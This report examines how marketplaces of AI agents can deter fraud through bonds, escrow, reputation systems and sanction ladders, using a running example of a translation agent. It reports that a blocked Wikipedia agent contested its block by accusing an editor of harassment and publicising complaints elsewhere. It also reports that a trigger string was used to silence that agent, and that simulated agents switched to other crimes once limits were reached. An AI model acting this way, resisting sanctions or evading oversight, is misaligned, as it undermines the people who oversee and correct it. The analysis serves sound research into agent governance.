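Suppose the translation company creates 1,000 fake agents that all claim to trust one another with $1,000. Every chain from an honest buyer to this group must still pass through the link from the proofreading agent, so at the start, honest buyers could have a combined total of at most $8 at risk with the group at once. AgentValve does not refund a cheated buyer, but each complaint reduces how much the group can take next.

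A new seller has no customers to vouch for it, so it pays a non-refundable fee and gets an equal amount of trust from one of a few agents that the system's designers chose as honest. This works well against whitewashing, because an operator that pays $8 to return under a new name can take at most $8 before complaints use up the trust it bought. An honest newcomer pays the same $8 but can reuse the trust after each satisfactory order and gradually earn more.

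In tests with between 1 and 10,000 fake identities, the money at risk stayed at the original limit. Under two simpler policies, which added up either positive ratings or the value of reported sales, it grew in proportion to the number of identities. The tests kept constant the trust that honest agents gave the attackers, so they mainly confirm that the software follows the mathematical proof and do not show how much trust a patient attacker could earn.

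An attacker can also act as a buyer and leave unfair complaints to destroy trust between honest agents. To limit this, AgentValve caps the length of a chain and makes attackers buy from honest sellers before anyone's trust network will carry their payments. If chains can have at most six links, attackers can destroy at most $5 of that trust for each dollar they have paid to honest sellers. On a network built from Ethereum data, the average damage was lower, peaking at $3.60 per dollar when chains could have up to eight links.

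Sparse trust in today's markets is a bigger practical obstacle. Zhang and colleagues built their Ethereum network from about six months of transactions, and it had only 1,055 participants and 1,628 links. With up to ten links per chain and eight chains per payment, AgentValve could route 50 of 100 sample payments. Another 44 were impossible with any number of links and chains because the two parties had too little trust between them. In a simulated network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, all 100 went through. A young marketplace that adopted AgentValve would turn away many honest sales.

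Cost also limits where this approach is useful. A payment over a single link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in Ethereum fees, not counting feedback. That is at most 3.5 per cent of the price of a six-dollar translation, but 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment, which Ramji and colleagues put at one cent.

AgentValve protects well against invented reviewers, but its most serious weakness is that it depends on buyers noticing fraud. If a law firm checks only the opening pages of its lease and misses invented pages later on, it will leave positive feedback, and the seller will gain trust by cheating. Even neutral feedback restores the trust that supported a bad sale, so the same seller can cheat repeatedly. The $8 limit applies to the money at risk at one moment, not to total losses over a year.

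### Ratings based on payments

Ramji and colleagues designed their defence, Anduin, to use existing payment records so that nobody would have to lock up money, get a credential or join a new system. If the law firm's agent already pays the proofreading agent, Anduin checks which translators the proofreading agent's other customers pay. Customers who have spent more with the proofreading agent count for more. A fake customer can send money back and forth between its own wallets for almost nothing, but to influence the law firm it has to spend real money with a seller the law firm already uses.

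The method was tested on 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, from March to August 2026. The best version correctly predicted the next new seller a buyer would choose 23.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.7 per cent for a simple count of each seller's customers. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20 per cent of what those buyers had spent, compared with 0.9 per cent under a standard recommendation method that counts shared customers.

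At that rate, misleading buyers who had spent $50 would cost about $10. This would deter a seller hoping to steal one $6 payment, but not one hoping to hold $500 for a client. The calculation also assumes that the attacker controls none of the sellers the buyer already uses. A payment shows that somebody bought something, but not that the work was honest. In a sanction ladder, Anduin is therefore most useful for making a lost reputation expensive to rebuild, and the marketplace would need another way to decide who deserves a penalty.

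### Privacy and small operators

A register of who owns which agent would reveal a lot about people's businesses and private lives, especially if it covered every marketplace. Hadfield and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive details with a neutral third party, which would release them only through a legal process after an agent had caused harm. In ordinary trade, a buyer could ignore identity, check that the seller has a valid identifier, or ask for specific parts of its profile.

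Confirming that an identifier is valid does not help against a Sybil attack, because a thousand valid identifiers may belong to one owner. The marketplace also needs to know whether two identifiers share an owner, though it does not need the owner's name. As with Friedman and Resnick's irreplaceable names, the registry could give each owner a different code for each marketplace, and all of the owner's agents there would share it.

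Like entry fees, identity checks burden small sellers most. Some people lack the documents that a registry accepts, and some have good reasons not to give them to a foreign company. Hadfield and colleagues argue that the requirements should depend on the risk, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. A marketplace could let unverified agents sell six-dollar translations but require a verified owner or a deposit before an agent holds clients' money.

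### Stolen and rented credentials

Even a perfect check at registration does not determine the price of a second identity, because people can lend their identities to others. In the earlier example of a lenient ladder, an operator could make $31 from each identity before leaving it. If a stranger will rent out a personhood credential for $5, the re-entry cost is only $5. Permanently banning the lender should raise the price, but only if the lender expects to use the marketplace, since a ban takes nothing from someone who never plans to run an agent.

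Theft causes the opposite problem, since the victim may be banned for the thief's offences. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that a certifying authority has to discover and revoke lost or stolen identities. But a generous replacement policy would let a banned operator seek a clean record by claiming that its key was stolen. A safer rule would be to cancel the old key immediately, attach its record to the replacement, and remove an offence only when evidence supports the claim of theft.

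### Standards and shared bans

Official standards for agent identity are at an early stage. Fisher and McCormack, who run the company Integra Ledger and the American Arbitration Association, wrote in April 2026 that the first authoritative government work had arrived only that February. This was the AI Agent Standards Initiative of NIST, the US standards institute, which included a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. In the previous eighteen months, every major cloud platform had launched its own identity system for agents, with no common standard. Visa and Mastercard had introduced systems for agent payments in October 2025.

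Without a common standard, a ban in one marketplace has little effect in the next. The translation company can be on its last warning in one place and a respected newcomer in another. Chaffer and colleagues want rulings to follow agents between platforms. Tomašev and colleagues propose shared hubs for reporting incidents and weaknesses, open only to vetted human overseers and approved monitoring systems so that attackers cannot exploit the information. Neither proposal provides a working list of banned operators.

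Such a list would also spread mistakes. Suppose an honest operator sells in ten marketplaces, and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly banning it in a given year. If the marketplaces act independently, the operator will probably lose a tenth of its markets at worst. If every ban applies everywhere, its chance of losing all ten in a year is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent.

It would be better for marketplaces to share the finding and each choose their own penalty. A marketplace could treat a ban elsewhere like the first failed audit in the earlier example of 1,000 translation agents, which raised the chance that an agent was dishonest from 5 to about 51 per cent. That would justify smaller orders and closer checks, but not immediate exclusion. Each shared record should state the offence, the evidence and an expiry date, because an agent could have been banned for anything from inventing ten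 pages to not paying a fee.

Giving each owner a separate code in each marketplace protects privacy, but it prevents marketplaces from sharing bans directly because the codes would not match. The registry could instead look up a banned owner's codes in other marketplaces and attach the finding behind the ban to them, without revealing the owner's name or where else it trades. This would give the registry considerable power over who can do business, so operators would need a way to appeal against its entries, and the registry would have to send corrections to any marketplace that had acted on a mistaken finding.

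## How large must a bond be, and when should it be forfeited?

An operator pays a bond before its agent starts work, so it cannot escape the penalty by abandoning its identity, as it could with a later fine. But honest operators must also put up the money, and the marketplace may take it from them by mistake.

### The smallest bond that deters

Let g be the extra profit from cheating compared with doing the job honestly, and p the chance that the marketplace establishes the violation. A bond B makes cheating unprofitable if pB is greater than g, or

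B > g/p.

Suppose the translation company charges $6 for a forty-page lease that costs it $4 to translate properly. Inventing ten of the pages saves it $1. If buyers and auditors catch 5 per cent of leases with invented pages, the bond has to be more than $20, over three times the price. An operator with no working translation software needs a larger bond, because it earns nothing unless it cheats. If it can invent a whole lease at no cost, it gains $6, so the bond has to be more than $120. Doubling the chance of detection would halve both minimum bonds.

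The bond also has to grow with the number of orders. If one $20 bond covers everything the company sells, the company can pad 100 leases in a day, gain $100 and lose at most $20. Suppose it takes 100 orders a day and buyers have 30 days to complain. A separate $20 bond for each of the 3,000 open orders would tie up $60,000. If the company padded all 3,000 leases, it would gain $3,000 and the marketplace would catch about 150 of them, so a shared bond of about $3,500 would be enough to take $20 for each one caught. A newcomer with a single open order still needs the full $20.

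The marketplace should hold the bond until the deadline for complaints has passed. Otherwise the company that posted it can withdraw the money before a customer, such as a law firm, has read enough of the agent's work to find a problem.

### How reputation can tempt an operator

How much an agent can gain by cheating depends on how much business customers entrust to it, which depends on its reputation. Gatta and colleagues model an operator that chooses in each period whether to work honestly or to cheat once and start again from a worse position. Its reputation has a level (how good its ratings are) and a maturity (how much evidence supports them). For example, a perfect score from two buyers attracts less business than the same score from two thousand.

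Level and maturity together determine v, the volume of business in each period. The operator's payoffs for one period are:

- cheating: (θ − κₛ)v − κᵣ
- honest work: fv − aκₛv − c

Here θ is the share of the volume that the operator can steal, f is its fee, κₛ is the stake as a share of the volume, and κᵣ is the cost of starting again. Good work costs c, and holding each unit of stake for one period costs a, for example in lost interest. The table uses a volume of 1, with θ = 0.6, f = 0.05, κᵣ = 0.02, c = 0.01 and a = 0.02.

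| | No stake | Stake of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Stake lost | 0 | −0.400 |
| Reset cost | −0.020 | −0.020 |
| Payoff from cheating | 0.580 | 0.180 |
| Fee | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Cost of holding the stake | 0 | −0.008 |
| Quality cost | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| Payoff from honest work | 0.040 | 0.032 |
| Advantage of cheating | 0.540 | 0.148 |

The loss of future income has to cover the remaining advantage. If the operator values future income as much as present income, it has to lose 14 periods of honest profit for cheating when there is no stake, but only five when the stake is 0.4. A stake of about 0.55 would remove the advantage altogether. The model assumes that a cheat always loses its stake. If half of all cheats escaped and nothing else changed, the stake would have to be about 1.13, more than the whole volume of business.

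A better reputation increases both the amount the operator can steal today and the fees it can earn later. Gatta and colleagues find that when reputation changes very slowly, the net effect depends on which is worth more. Let β be the value today of one unit of income in the next period. A permanent fee of f per unit of volume is then worth f/(1 − β). If β is 0.9, the fees in the example are worth 0.5, less than the 0.6 the operator can steal, so a better reputation makes cheating more tempting. If β is 0.95, the fees are worth 1.0, and a better reputation makes the operator more careful.

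The stake of 0.4 can reverse the effect of reputation, so that the operator has more to lose as its reputation grows. With β at 0.9, the stake reduces what the operator can steal to 0.2, while future fees are still worth 0.42 after the cost of holding the stake.

A stake can also be too expensive to hold. If the holding cost per period, a, is greater than 1 − β, holding the stake forever costs more than losing it once, so a larger stake can make cheating more tempting for a busy agent. In the slow-reputation case, a larger stake never makes cheating the better choice where honesty was better before, as long as the holding cost stays below the fee and the stake stays below what the operator can steal. Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens when the holding cost uses up the entire fee. In the example, this would happen at 12.5 per cent per period, and honest work would no longer cover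 its costs.

In numerical solutions of the full model, with a stealable share of 0.7 and a fee of 0.06, larger stakes generally reduced the range of reputations at which cheating was the best choice. Forcing a cheat to restart from nothing generally deterred cheating better than letting it continue under the same name with worse ratings, because the old name kept its long record. A marketplace that seizes a bond but lets the agent keep trading should therefore also give less weight to the agent's earlier ratings.

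A larger stake leads even honest operators to put less effort into quality, because it makes future business less profitable and gives them less reason to invest in winning it. If the translation company had to post a bond meant to stop deliberate padding, it could spend less on the file reader and make more accidental errors. Gatta and colleagues recommend keeping the stake as small as deterrence allows. Paying interest on deposits would also help by reducing the cost of holding them.

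### Staking money on a single claim

A seller can also put up a bond for one claim about one product. Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, tested this with 250 people and about 5,000 rounds of product sales. Half the participants shopped in a market with only ratings, and half in one where sellers could also offer a "truth warrant", a deposit backing a claim of high quality (described in a working paper on the experiment, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces*, 2025).

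The participants played seven rounds as buyers and bought from software sellers, which advertised every product as high quality. After each round, a seller could change its brand for free and erase its ratings. A buyer who received a low-quality product under a warrant could pay a small fee to challenge the claim and win the deposit of 8 units. Products with a warrant sold for 12 units and others for 10, which gave the sellers these profits:

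| | No warrant | Warrant |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, as advertised | 4 | 6 |
| Low quality, no challenge | 8 | 10 |
| Low quality, successful challenge | – | 2 |

A cheat that lost its deposit still made a profit of 2, but an honest seller with a warrant made 6. Honest selling is therefore more profitable if buyers challenge more than half of false claims. The deposit matched the buyer's loss from a bad product. It would have had to be more than 10 for a caught cheat to lose money.

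A warrant was associated with 0.31 more units sold per round, and each additional net positive rating with 0.16. The working paper calls warrants nearly twice as effective as reputation, but this compares a warrant with only one more good rating, and two more would be associated with about the same increase. The result for newcomers is more striking, since products with a warrant made their first sale about 3.3 rounds earlier in a seven-round game. According to Lei and colleagues, the deposits also reduced cheating and increased honest sellers' profits.

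These results come from an experimental market whose software had access to the true quality of every product and decided every challenge correctly. The working paper proposes a jury of other users for real markets, but the experiment did not test one.

Lei and colleagues, who later tested warrants with language-model agents as both buyers and sellers, calculate that in their version a false claim earns the seller 6 − 8p dollars, where p is the chance of a challenge, and an honest sale earns $4. Honesty is therefore more profitable only if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims. With an $8 deposit and a $1 fee, a challenge is worthwhile for a buyer who thinks the claim has more than a one-in-eight chance of being false. The deposit also deters a seller that is about to leave the market and no longer cares about its ratings.

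A voluntary bond works only if buyers avoid claims that lack one. Otherwise, as Lei and colleagues point out, a dishonest seller will post no bond on its false claims. An open marketplace should therefore require bonds for jobs where buyers cannot easily judge the risk.

### Escrow and who releases the money

Escrow means that a third party, which may be a program, holds the buyer's payment until the seller has done the work. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, a draft Ethereum standard, describe a basic version for AI agents:

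1. The buyer creates a job with a deadline and names an evaluator, who will judge the work.
2. Buyer and seller agree on a price, and the buyer pays it into the contract, a program on the blockchain.
3. The seller submits a reference to the finished work.
4. The evaluator either accepts the work, which releases the payment to the seller, or rejects it, which returns the money to the buyer.
5. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a full refund.

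This gives buyers far more protection than a direct x402 payment, which the facilitator never returns. But the escrow contains only the buyer's money, so a rejected seller loses only its fee and the cost of its work. The translation company earns $2 from honest work and $3 from a padded lease if nobody notices. If the evaluator catches 5 per cent of padded leases, padding still earns $2.70 on average. Because a rejected seller also loses the $6 payment, the bond needed to deter padding falls from $20 to $14. Escrow alone would be enough if the evaluator caught more than one padded lease in six.

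After the seller submits its work, only the evaluator can accept or reject it, and the basic contract has no appeal and no partial payment. The buyer may act as evaluator, so the law firm could read the translation, reject it and take back its $6. An independent evaluator prevents this unless it is secretly working for one side. The evaluator can also be a program, which could easily count the pages of a lease but would struggle to tell whether the lease was invented.

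One contributor to the *ERC-8183* discussion forum suggested that evaluators should also post bonds, and that the system should choose them partly at random so that buyers cannot pick a friendly one. But the team behind a trial evaluator service wrote there that it did not require a stake for now and had switched to a fixed fee per evaluation for small jobs. A fixed fee can easily exceed the price of a 26-cent service, so the cheapest sales will probably need spot checks instead.

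Holding the fee in escrow does not protect other money the client hands over. In one of the draft's examples, an agent exchanges one digital currency for another. The contract holds the agent's fee but passes the client's capital to the agent before the work starts. If the agent disappears, the client gets back only the fee. The matching deposit that a marketplace could demand from ownerless agents would make sense here too.

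### Taking part of the bond

A marketplace need not take the whole bond for every violation. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that an agent that breaks its contract should lose the payment in escrow plus a penalty proportional to the violation's severity. This follows Stigler's argument for marginal deterrence. In the lease example, each invented page saves the company 10 cents, so the penalty for each one should be at least $2 if the chance of detection is 5 per cent.

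The bond is used up after ten invented pages. Buyers are more likely to notice a lease with thirty, which helps, but the marketplace may also need a heavier sanction, such as a role ban.

Ethereum's penalties depend on how many participants offend at about the same time. Its validators, the computers that propose and check new blocks of transactions, each have a stake that they can lose for contradicting their own earlier messages. eth2book's *Slashing*, a chapter of an online handbook, gives the formula for the main penalty:

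min(B, 3SB/T),

where B is the validator's balance, S is the total stake of all validators slashed within 18 days before or after it, and T is the total stake on the network. If validators with 5 per cent of the stake offend together, each loses 15 per cent of its balance, as Figment's *Beyond the Basics* explains. If a third of the stake is involved, they lose everything. A validator that offends alone loses very little.

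*Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives* explains why this also helps against multiple identities. A large operator's mistakes are likely to recur across all its accounts, even those that look independent. If the translation company runs fifty agents under fifty names, a broken file reader will probably affect all of them in the same week. The penalty then rises without anyone having to prove that the agents share an owner. In *EIP-7716*, dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues (2024) propose a similar rule for validators that go offline, with a penalty based on how far offline stake exceeds its recent average.

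A marketplace could not copy the formula unchanged. Among 1,000 sellers with equal bonds of $20, a seller that cheated alone would lose only 0.3 per cent of its bond, or 6 cents, so the marketplace would need an ordinary penalty as well, with the higher penalty for simultaneous failures added to it. The formula would also punish innocent sellers that use the same language model. If a faulty update made 300 of the 1,000 sellers invent pages in the same month, each would lose 90 per cent of its bond for the model supplier's mistake.

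Sellers might refuse to post bonds on those terms. *Adversarial procurement in blockchains* (2026) raises this problem for computers that compete to supply mathematical proofs. Their operators may be less willing to put up collateral if they can lose it because of someone else's attack, even when they have done their own work. According to the paper, shared penalties are practical if the stakes are small. A sensible rule for a marketplace would be to quarantine agents when a fault affects everyone using a particular model, and to reserve the higher penalty for clusters that a shared model does not explain.

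### Taking a bond by mistake

A larger bond is a stronger deterrent, but it also makes false positives more costly. The translation company makes a $2 profit on an honest order. If the marketplace wrongly takes a $20 bond on 1 per cent of honest orders, the company loses an average of 20 cents per order, a tenth of its profit. With a $120 bond and the same error rate, it would lose $1.20, more than half its profit. Better evidence can reduce these losses without weakening the deterrent. When the cause of a failure is unclear, the marketplace should freeze the bond and take it only after establishing a violation.

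Ethereum's penalties were meant for attackers but have mostly fallen on careless operators. According to eth2book, nearly every slashing so far happened because an operator ran the same validator on two machines at once, perhaps to keep it online more reliably. The handbook calls the initial penalty, then 1/32 of the validator's balance, unduly harsh on small operators who had made this mistake. Figment gives a newer figure of 1/4096. Ethereum can accept such a small initial penalty because the main danger is a coordinated attack, which the larger penalty covers, but a marketplace also has to deter sellers that cheat alone.

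The marketplace also has to decide who receives the forfeited money. Ethereum destroys most of it and pays a small reward for reporting the offence. A marketplace should compensate the buyer, but only for the actual loss, because a buyer who could win $20 over a $6 translation would have a reason to invent complaints.

### Insurance and operators with little money

Bonds for high-value work can be more than most operators can afford. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of government for markets of AI agents, calculates a stake of $376,259 for one high-risk task. Honest agents get the stake back but cannot use the money in the meantime. Even a reduced stake of $324,000 would cost an operator about $89 a day in lost returns. *AgentCity* acknowledges that only operators with cheap or idle capital could take part, and suggests that smaller ones pool their stakes.

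Pooling makes bonds affordable but weakens their effect. Suppose twenty small translation companies each contribute $1 to a $20 bond. A member that pads a lease saves $1 and has a 5 per cent chance of being caught and losing its $1 share, so its own expected loss is only 5 cents. The other members bear the rest. They could expel the cheat, but it might rejoin under a new name.

Insurance has the same weakness if it pays the penalty for a deliberate violation. It is better suited to accidental losses that are too large for the bond to cover. If an invented page costs the law firm $5,000, an insurer could compensate the firm while the translation company lost its own $20, so the bond would still deter padding.

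An insurer also has to worry about many agents failing at once. *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of total losses:

σ²G²[ρ + (1 − ρ)H].

In insurance terms, σ² is the variance of losses on one unit of cover, G is the total amount covered, ρ is the correlation between failures, and H measures how concentrated the cover is. For 100 equal operators, H is 0.01. If their failures are independent, the standard deviation of total losses is a tenth of what it would be if one operator held all the cover. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 55 per cent of that single-operator figure, and adding thousands more operators barely reduces it. An insurer whose clients all use one language model therefore takes much more risk than one with the same number of independent clients. Pledging the same money in two marketplaces doubles G,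 which makes the variance of total losses four times as large.

A small seller could instead build up its bond from its earnings. If the marketplace withheld $2 from each $6 sale, a new translation agent would have a $20 bond after ten sales. Until then, the marketplace could limit it to one open order at a time and check more of its work. If auditors caught half of all padded leases during this period, a bond of just over $2 would deter padding, and the seller would have that much after its second sale.

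## How should warnings, role bans, suspensions and exclusion work for software agents?

A new seller with a bond of a few dollars has little money to lose, so a marketplace also needs penalties that restrict what an agent may do. Many agents keep no memory from one job to the next, so Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, a set of proposed rules for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, concludes that the platform has to enforce penalties itself. The operator's attention matters too. For the translation agent, the possibilities look like this:

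| Rung | Agent that remembers | Agent that does not | Attentive operator | Absent operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | May check its pages more carefully | No change | Can repair the file reader | No change |
| Rate limit | Can choose which orders to take | Keeps trying, but the marketplace refuses the excess | Loses sales until the repair | Fewer false pages reach buyers |
| Role ban | Can move to a permitted role | Keeps offering translations that nobody can order | Repairs the agent or gives up the role | No translations reach buyers |
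| Suspension | Can wait, or complain elsewhere | Every request fails | Repairs the agent, waits, or takes a new name | The same fault returns when the suspension ends |
| Permanent exclusion | Can look for another market | Every request fails | Leaves, or takes a new name | The agent stays out |

An agent that remembers a penalty may not accept it. In March 2026, volunteer editors blocked an AI agent that had been writing Wikipedia articles in violation of the site's rules. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the agent could still post on its own discussion page, where it accused an editor of harassment. The editors then removed that permission too, and the agent complained on a blog and on a social network for AI agents.

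The agent's operator seems to have been attentive but not cooperative. An editor had first silenced the agent with a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in its language model. The string later stopped working, and another look at the public code suggested that the operator had changed the code in between. The block on editing articles remained effective throughout.

### Warnings

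A marketplace can attach a warning to every new order, so that even an agent without memory receives it each time. Johnson also proposes an address where agents and operators can look up the rules and their current standing. They would be responsible for checking it and could not use ignorance as an excuse. Reading a warning may not change how an agent behaves. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats it as unknown whether disapproval from other agents changes an agent's later conduct.

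The marketplace should therefore also send the warning to the operator, with the order number, the false pages and a deadline for a reply. Suppose 25 of the translation agent's 100 daily orders are scanned leases, and 4 per cent of those come back with false pages. That is one false lease a day, so customers would receive about seven more during a one-week deadline. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for supervising autonomous robots, recommends a maximum time between detecting a problem and responding to it. The marketplace could pause the translation agent's orders for scanned documents as soon as it sends the warning, and let the other 75 orders a day continue.

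If nobody replies to a warning by the deadline, the marketplace should move to the next sanction even without a second offence, because repeating the warning to an absent operator will not help.

### Rate limits and role bans

A rate limit caps how many orders an agent can take. If a translation agent pads 10 per cent of its translations, cutting it from 100 orders a day to 10 reduces padded translations from ten a day to one. A rate limit suits cases where the evidence is still weak, because an honest seller keeps some income.

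Software can enforce a limit on one kind of misconduct, but agents may then switch to another. In 12 runs of a simulated town built by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, the software allowed each type of crime up to a fixed limit and refused the rest. No run exceeded its limits, but in one of them the agents used up their allowance for intimidation and moved on to punching. Likewise, an agent banned from selling translations could sell "summaries" of the same misread leases, so a role ban should cover every service that depends on the faulty part.

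*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid) suggests several restrictions of this kind for agents that collude. A platform could close an agent's communication channels, cut off its access to shared memory, withdraw its tools or limit how far ahead it plans. An open marketplace can refuse an agent's messages and its requests to the marketplace's own services, but it cannot limit the planning of software that runs on somebody else's computer.

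The same difficulty affects their proposal to lower an agent's score during training. They cite a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing algorithms colluded less as the penalty for high prices grew, until collusion almost disappeared. The researchers built that penalty into the algorithms' learning rule, but in a marketplace, the operator or its model supplier controls the training.

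### Suspensions

Suspending an agent immediately can cause harm. *ARC-2* gives the example of a robot that loses its authorisation while moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. The robot should first bring the patient to a supported position, then hand over to a qualified person, and stop by itself only if nobody takes over in time. Only the most serious dangers justify an immediate stop.

For the translation agent, the marketplace should block new orders immediately and deal with open orders separately. A law firm that needs its lease translated by tomorrow could choose between a refund and a transfer to another seller. If the agent holds clients' money, the marketplace has to secure that money before cutting off the agent's access, or the suspension could leave clients unable to get it back.

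If a suspension is too long, an operator can work out that it would lose less by relaunching the agent under a new name. In the earlier example, the company lost about 500 orders while its sales recovered after a relaunch. It would lose 3,000 during a 30-day suspension, so waiting is better only if the suspension lasts less than five days. At a profit of $2 per order, a new identity would have to cost $5,000 on top of the lost orders before the company preferred to wait 30 days. A marketplace that cannot recognise returning operators should therefore keep suspensions short, or end them when the operator repairs the agent.

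Requiring proof of repair before a suspension ends also prevents an agent with an absent operator from returning after 30 days with the same broken file reader.

### Johnson's ladder

Johnson combines these penalties in a ladder that runs from warnings through rate limits and loss of privileges to bans. More severe violations count for more, and an agent moves up only if it commits enough violations within a set period, so occasional errors do not add up. At the higher levels, the platform notifies the operator, who can pause the agent, fix it and resume.

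This scheme gives a low weight to false or poor content and a high weight to coordinated manipulation and abuse of the system. That makes sense for a knowledge base where other agents can object to a contribution before it is accepted. A marketplace should not copy these weights, because the buyer has usually paid for the translation and may already have relied on it. Ten invented pages in a translated lease would count as a content violation, but they could cost a law firm more than a rigged rating would.

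Johnson simulated the system with 100 agents over 500 rounds, 30 times in each of two scenarios. No agent in any run reached even the first level of sanctions, and switching the sanctions off changed none of the results, so the simulations did not test the sanctions ladder. Either the reputation system had already reduced the influence of bad agents, or the thresholds were too lenient. Johnson reports false-positive rates for sanctions of 3.3 and 6.8 per cent in the two scenarios, but the figures are identical with sanctions switched off, so they don't show how often the ladder would punish innocent agents.

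### Quarantine for broken agents

Johnson's version of quarantine reduces a malfunctioning agent's voting weight and moves its contributions to a low-priority queue. An operator can start the quarantine by reporting that its own agent is faulty. If nobody repairs the agent in time, it moves to the ordinary ladder of sanctions, because permanently broken agents would otherwise use up reviewers' time.

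The deadline is also a good idea for marketplaces, and so is self-reporting if the report comes before the first complaint. Otherwise, operators caught padding could claim that their file reader was broken.

Telling a malfunction from fraud is harder. Johnson suggests that random errors indicate a malfunction, and that errors which vary systematically with the quality of the content indicate intent. This test could easily misjudge the translation agent, because a broken file reader that fails only on scanned leases makes systematic errors, and a dishonest operator can pad orders at random to imitate a malfunction. Looking at what the errors have in common would be more informative. If false pages appear wherever the scan is poor, the file reader is the likely cause, but if they appear near the end of long leases, for customers who never complain, somebody probably put them there deliberately.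 Johnson did not test the effect of quarantine separately either.

### Which offences skip the lower rungs

A light first response makes sense when the offence could be an accident and the buyer can recover the loss. Neither is true of an agent that empties a client's account. Offences against the penalty system itself, such as trading under a second name during a ban, should also skip the warning, because the operator has already shown that it will not respect one. Once the marketplace has established what happened, the translation company might face these responses:

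| What happened | First response | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| The reader dropped pages and the model filled the gap | Quarantine for scanned documents, no offence recorded | The agent passes a test on the scans that failed |
| The company knew of the fault and kept selling | Role ban on all translation, one offence recorded | Repair, then a trial period |
| The company told the agent to pad leases | Forfeited bond and suspension of all its agents | Fixed term, then a trial period with larger bonds |
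| The company bought praise through other identities | Removal of the ratings and a ban on posting new ones | New ratings only from verified sales |
| The agent took money it held for a client | Exclusion of the company | Successful appeal only |

Suspected collusion needs more caution. Idowu and colleagues warn that harsh penalties can discourage useful cooperation, such as two translators splitting a 400-page contract. It can also be very hard to show which agent, or which part of its training, produced a coordinated outcome. They therefore scale the response to the strength of the evidence as well as to repetition. A weak sign leads to closer monitoring, a stronger one leads to an audit and restricted communication, and only strong evidence leads to a sanction.

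### Counting offences

If a company runs twenty copies of an agent and each copy gets two warnings before a suspension, the company can collect forty warnings without losing a copy. Counting warnings by operator prevents this. Wikipedia's bot policy has long taken this approach with simpler programs. Each bot has its own account, but the account's page must clearly identify its operator, who is responsible for the bot's edits and for repairing any damage it causes.

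However, judging operators by their total number of bad orders would be unfair to large ones. A company with 10,000 orders and a 1 per cent error rate has 100 bad orders, while one with 50 orders and a 10 per cent error rate has only five. The marketplace should look at the error rate and count a single fault once. If the file reader breaks on Monday morning and spoils forty leases before anyone notices, that is one incident when the marketplace decides whether to escalate sanctions. Any false lease sold after the company learns of the fault still counts separately.

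Grouping offences by fault would let a cheat pad a hundred leases in one day and call it a single incident. The exception should therefore apply only when the company can show the fault and explain why it affected those orders.

### How fast a record should fade

An old offence is weak evidence of how an agent will behave if its software has changed several times since. But if offences expire after a fixed period, an operator can leave an offending identity unused until its record is clear.

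Johnson's reputation score avoids this. The system keeps two totals for each agent, α for good outcomes and β for bad ones, and calculates

α / (α + β).

While an agent is inactive in the simulation, its totals of good and bad outcomes both shrink by about 1 per cent a round, so they halve in 69 rounds. An agent with 40 good outcomes and 10 bad ones has a score of 0.80. After 69 idle rounds the totals are 20 and 5, so the score is still 0.80, but new work now affects it more. Ten good orders in a row would raise the score to 0.86, compared with 0.83 if the old record had kept its full weight.

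For a sanction ladder, clean audits are a better measure than time or sales. In the earlier example of 1,000 translation agents, about six clean audits offset one flag. If the marketplace audits one order in twenty, six audits take about 120 orders. The translation company would need more than a day to complete that many, and a seller with one order a day would need four months. The audits should include the kind of order that went wrong, because six audits of ordinary text files would not detect a scanner fault.

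If an offence fades too slowly from a seller's record, the operator has a reason to start again under a new name. If a single offence leaves a seller worse off for a year than a newcomer would be after a month, only operators that the marketplace can trace will keep the old name.

### Earning a way back

In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper from a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues distinguish sanctions from the arrangements that make them understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible. They argue that groups of agents do not simply need more punishment, and they want experiments to compare ways of repairing cooperation as well as ways of enforcing rules. The paper proposes a research programme and does not show which way of repairing cooperation works best.

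The Wikipedia case shows why a penalty should come with a clear reason. According to Gizmodo, the blocked agent's blog described the block as "fair", since the agent had never applied for approval, but also included the complaint that "There was no triggering event". A notice that named the rule and the first edit that broke it would have answered this complaint and told the operator what to do next.

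*ARC-2* has the most detailed route back. It points out that if every suspension is permanent, operators will try to avoid detection instead of correcting faults. For the translation agent, its four steps would be:

1. The agent translates scanned leases, but a person approves each one before delivery.
2. It works for a set period on a limited range of orders under full supervision.
3. An auditor confirms what caused the false pages and that the repair has removed the cause.
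4. If the marketplace had withdrawn its permission altogether, the agent repeats the full entry test.

Restrictions take effect automatically under this scheme, but only a person can lift them, because restoring a dangerous system does more harm than keeping a safe one waiting. Nobody has tested the scheme on real or simulated systems, and it would be expensive for a seller of 26-cent services. Such a seller could instead pay to take an automated test.

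The choice of test matters more than its length. If the old fault put false pages into 4 per cent of scanned leases, an unrepaired agent would still process 20 randomly chosen leases without an error 44 per cent of the time (0.96²⁰). It would take 74 clean leases to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Testing the agent on a handful of scans that the reader had already failed to read could be enough to show whether the fault has been repaired.

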